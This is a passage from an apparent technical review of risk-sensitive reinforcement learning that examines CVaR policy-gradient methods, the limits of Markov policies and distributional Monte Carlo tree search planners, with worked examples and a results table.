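where z_min and z_max are the ends of the range of returns. For returns between 0 and 100, γ = 0.95, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, that is 20 million grid points, so the bound offers little practical guidance. Their algorithm converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero, even if it stops each policy evaluation early. The number of updates grows in inverse proportion to the tolerance. The proof assumes that the gradients are smooth and that the quantile stays clear of the boundaries between grid points. Always paying in the example with two gambles is also a stationary point for a standard policy formula, so the guarantee does not rule out a CVaR of −10 where 79 is available.

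The algorithm was tested on a grid of nine squares with a short route past a cliff and a longer, safe one. At α = 0.1 the agent learned the safe route. It needed about a quarter as many samples as a method without a critic, but slightly more computing time. The test supports the claim about efficiency, but the task involves little more than a single choice between two routes.

A critic can also supply feedback at every step. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a second gradient for the individual quantiles below α, which average to CVaR. After each reward, the algorithm finds the quantile level that matches the episode's progress so far. It makes an action more likely if the result exceeds the critic's estimate at that level, and less likely otherwise. It is not known whether updates from this second gradient converge from an arbitrary start,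 but a designer can phase them out during training.

Luo and Delage compared methods in ten training runs per task, with batches of only 20 episodes. In a maze with α = 0.1, the plain CVaR gradient failed, and the predictive method gained some reward before failing too. They blame the difficulty of learning the tail probabilities. Return capping, which trains a Markov policy on the telescoping reward for CVaR, found good routes but not always the safe one, even though they gave it the quantile of the optimal policy. Their own method settled on the safe route.

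It also did best in a version of Lunar Lander where landing on the right adds random noise to the reward. The predictive method failed again, and only Luo and Delage's agent came close to always landing on the left. Since the noise averages zero, avoiding it doesn't lower the average reward, so this task tests how well a method learns more than how it trades the mean against the tail.

### The best policy of a limited class

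Muni and colleagues point out that most of these methods search only Markov policies. Following the gradient can therefore lead to the best Markov policy but miss a better non-Markov one.

In the earlier example, the agent receives a first reward of 0 or 10 and then chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble. Suppose it gambles with probability p regardless of the first reward. Its CVaR at α = ¾ is then 7.33 − 0.67p, so a gradient method finds the best Markov policy, which always takes the 4. Even with more episodes or a better critic, the method would not find the policy that gambles only after a 0, which has a CVaR of 8.

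The fix is to give the policy the reward collected so far, or stock c, as an input. The gradient formula stays the same, with π_θ(a | x, c) in place of π_θ(a | x). Kim and Min's predictor already receives the reward so far, but their policy does not. They acknowledge that the best policy may depend on history, and expect designers to include the main factors in the state. Luo and Delage choose Markov policies for simplicity. Adding stock would remove this limit but not the risk of poor local optima.

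### Tree search with a risk measure

Monte Carlo tree search plans by simulating many episodes from the current state and storing the results in a tree of actions and next states. The standard version, UCT, keeps an average for each action. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, introduced two versions that keep a distribution instead. CATSO uses a fixed grid of outcomes and PATSO uses an adjustable set of them. Each simulation works as follows:

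1. In each state, draw a random distribution for every action, centred on the stored one, and compute its CVaR. Add a bonus proportional to n^(1/4)/√m, where n counts visits to the state and m counts tries of the action, and take the action with the highest total.
2. On reaching a state that is not yet in the tree, finish the episode with a fixed policy.
3. On the way back, reduce each state x′ to a single number V(x′), the average of its actions' CVaRs weighted by how often the search has tried each one.
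4. Add r + γV(x′) to the stored distribution of the action that led to x′.

As the search concentrates on the best action, V(x′) approaches the highest CVaR available in x′. The search therefore solves the recursion for dynamic CVaR. Trinh and colleagues prove that the error in the value at the root shrinks as 1/√n after n simulations, if the tree has finite depth and each state has a unique best action. CATSO's grid and PATSO's limit on the number of outcomes each add further error. The stored distributions represent everything beyond the next state as one risk-adjusted number, so they are not return distributions.

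The selection rule is consistent for dynamic CVaR, because the search picks actions by the same score that it backs up. For static CVaR, the rule has the same inconsistency as distorted action selection. In the coin example, it chooses the sure 1, which gives a CVaR of 1 instead of 5, and more simulations only make this choice more certain. In both of Lim and Malik's processes, it chooses the sure 0.05, which gives a static CVaR of 0.05 when 0.55 was available. Distorted action selection made that mistake in only one of them.

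Trinh and colleagues state that their target is not static CVaR, yet they evaluate the resulting plans by the static CVaR of simulated episodes, with 50 random seeds and 200 episodes for each:

| Task | UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky treasure, α = 0.25 | −10.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Vehicle routing, α = 0.05 | −31.7 | −31.4 | −28.2 |
| Windy cliff, α = 0.05 | −14.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Betting, α = 0.25 | −16.0 | −5.6 | −13.7 |
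| Guarded maze, α = 0.25 | −0.132 | −0.042 | −0.039 |

In the treasure task, the score of 2 is the best possible. The safe option yields 2, while the risky one yields 500 with probability 0.4 and at most −1 otherwise, so the worst quarter of outcomes under any risky plan averages at most −1. The static and dynamic objectives agree in this task. In the other tasks, the gains over UCT are mostly large, but UCT maximises the average return, and none of the planners in the comparison targets static CVaR. A planner could target it by fixing a threshold, recording the reward accumulated so far at each node, and backing up the average amount by which the final return falls short of the threshold.

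Trinh and colleagues also measured how far each planner's estimate at the root was from the best dynamic CVaR. In all three tasks where CATSO and PATSO had different static scores, the planner with the more accurate estimate had the worse static CVaR. In vehicle routing, for example, CATSO's error was 1.4 and PATSO's was 5.1, but PATSO's routes had the better static CVaR. The mismatch between dynamic and static CVaR could explain this, but so could noise, since an inaccurate estimate of a plan's value can still rank the actions correctly.
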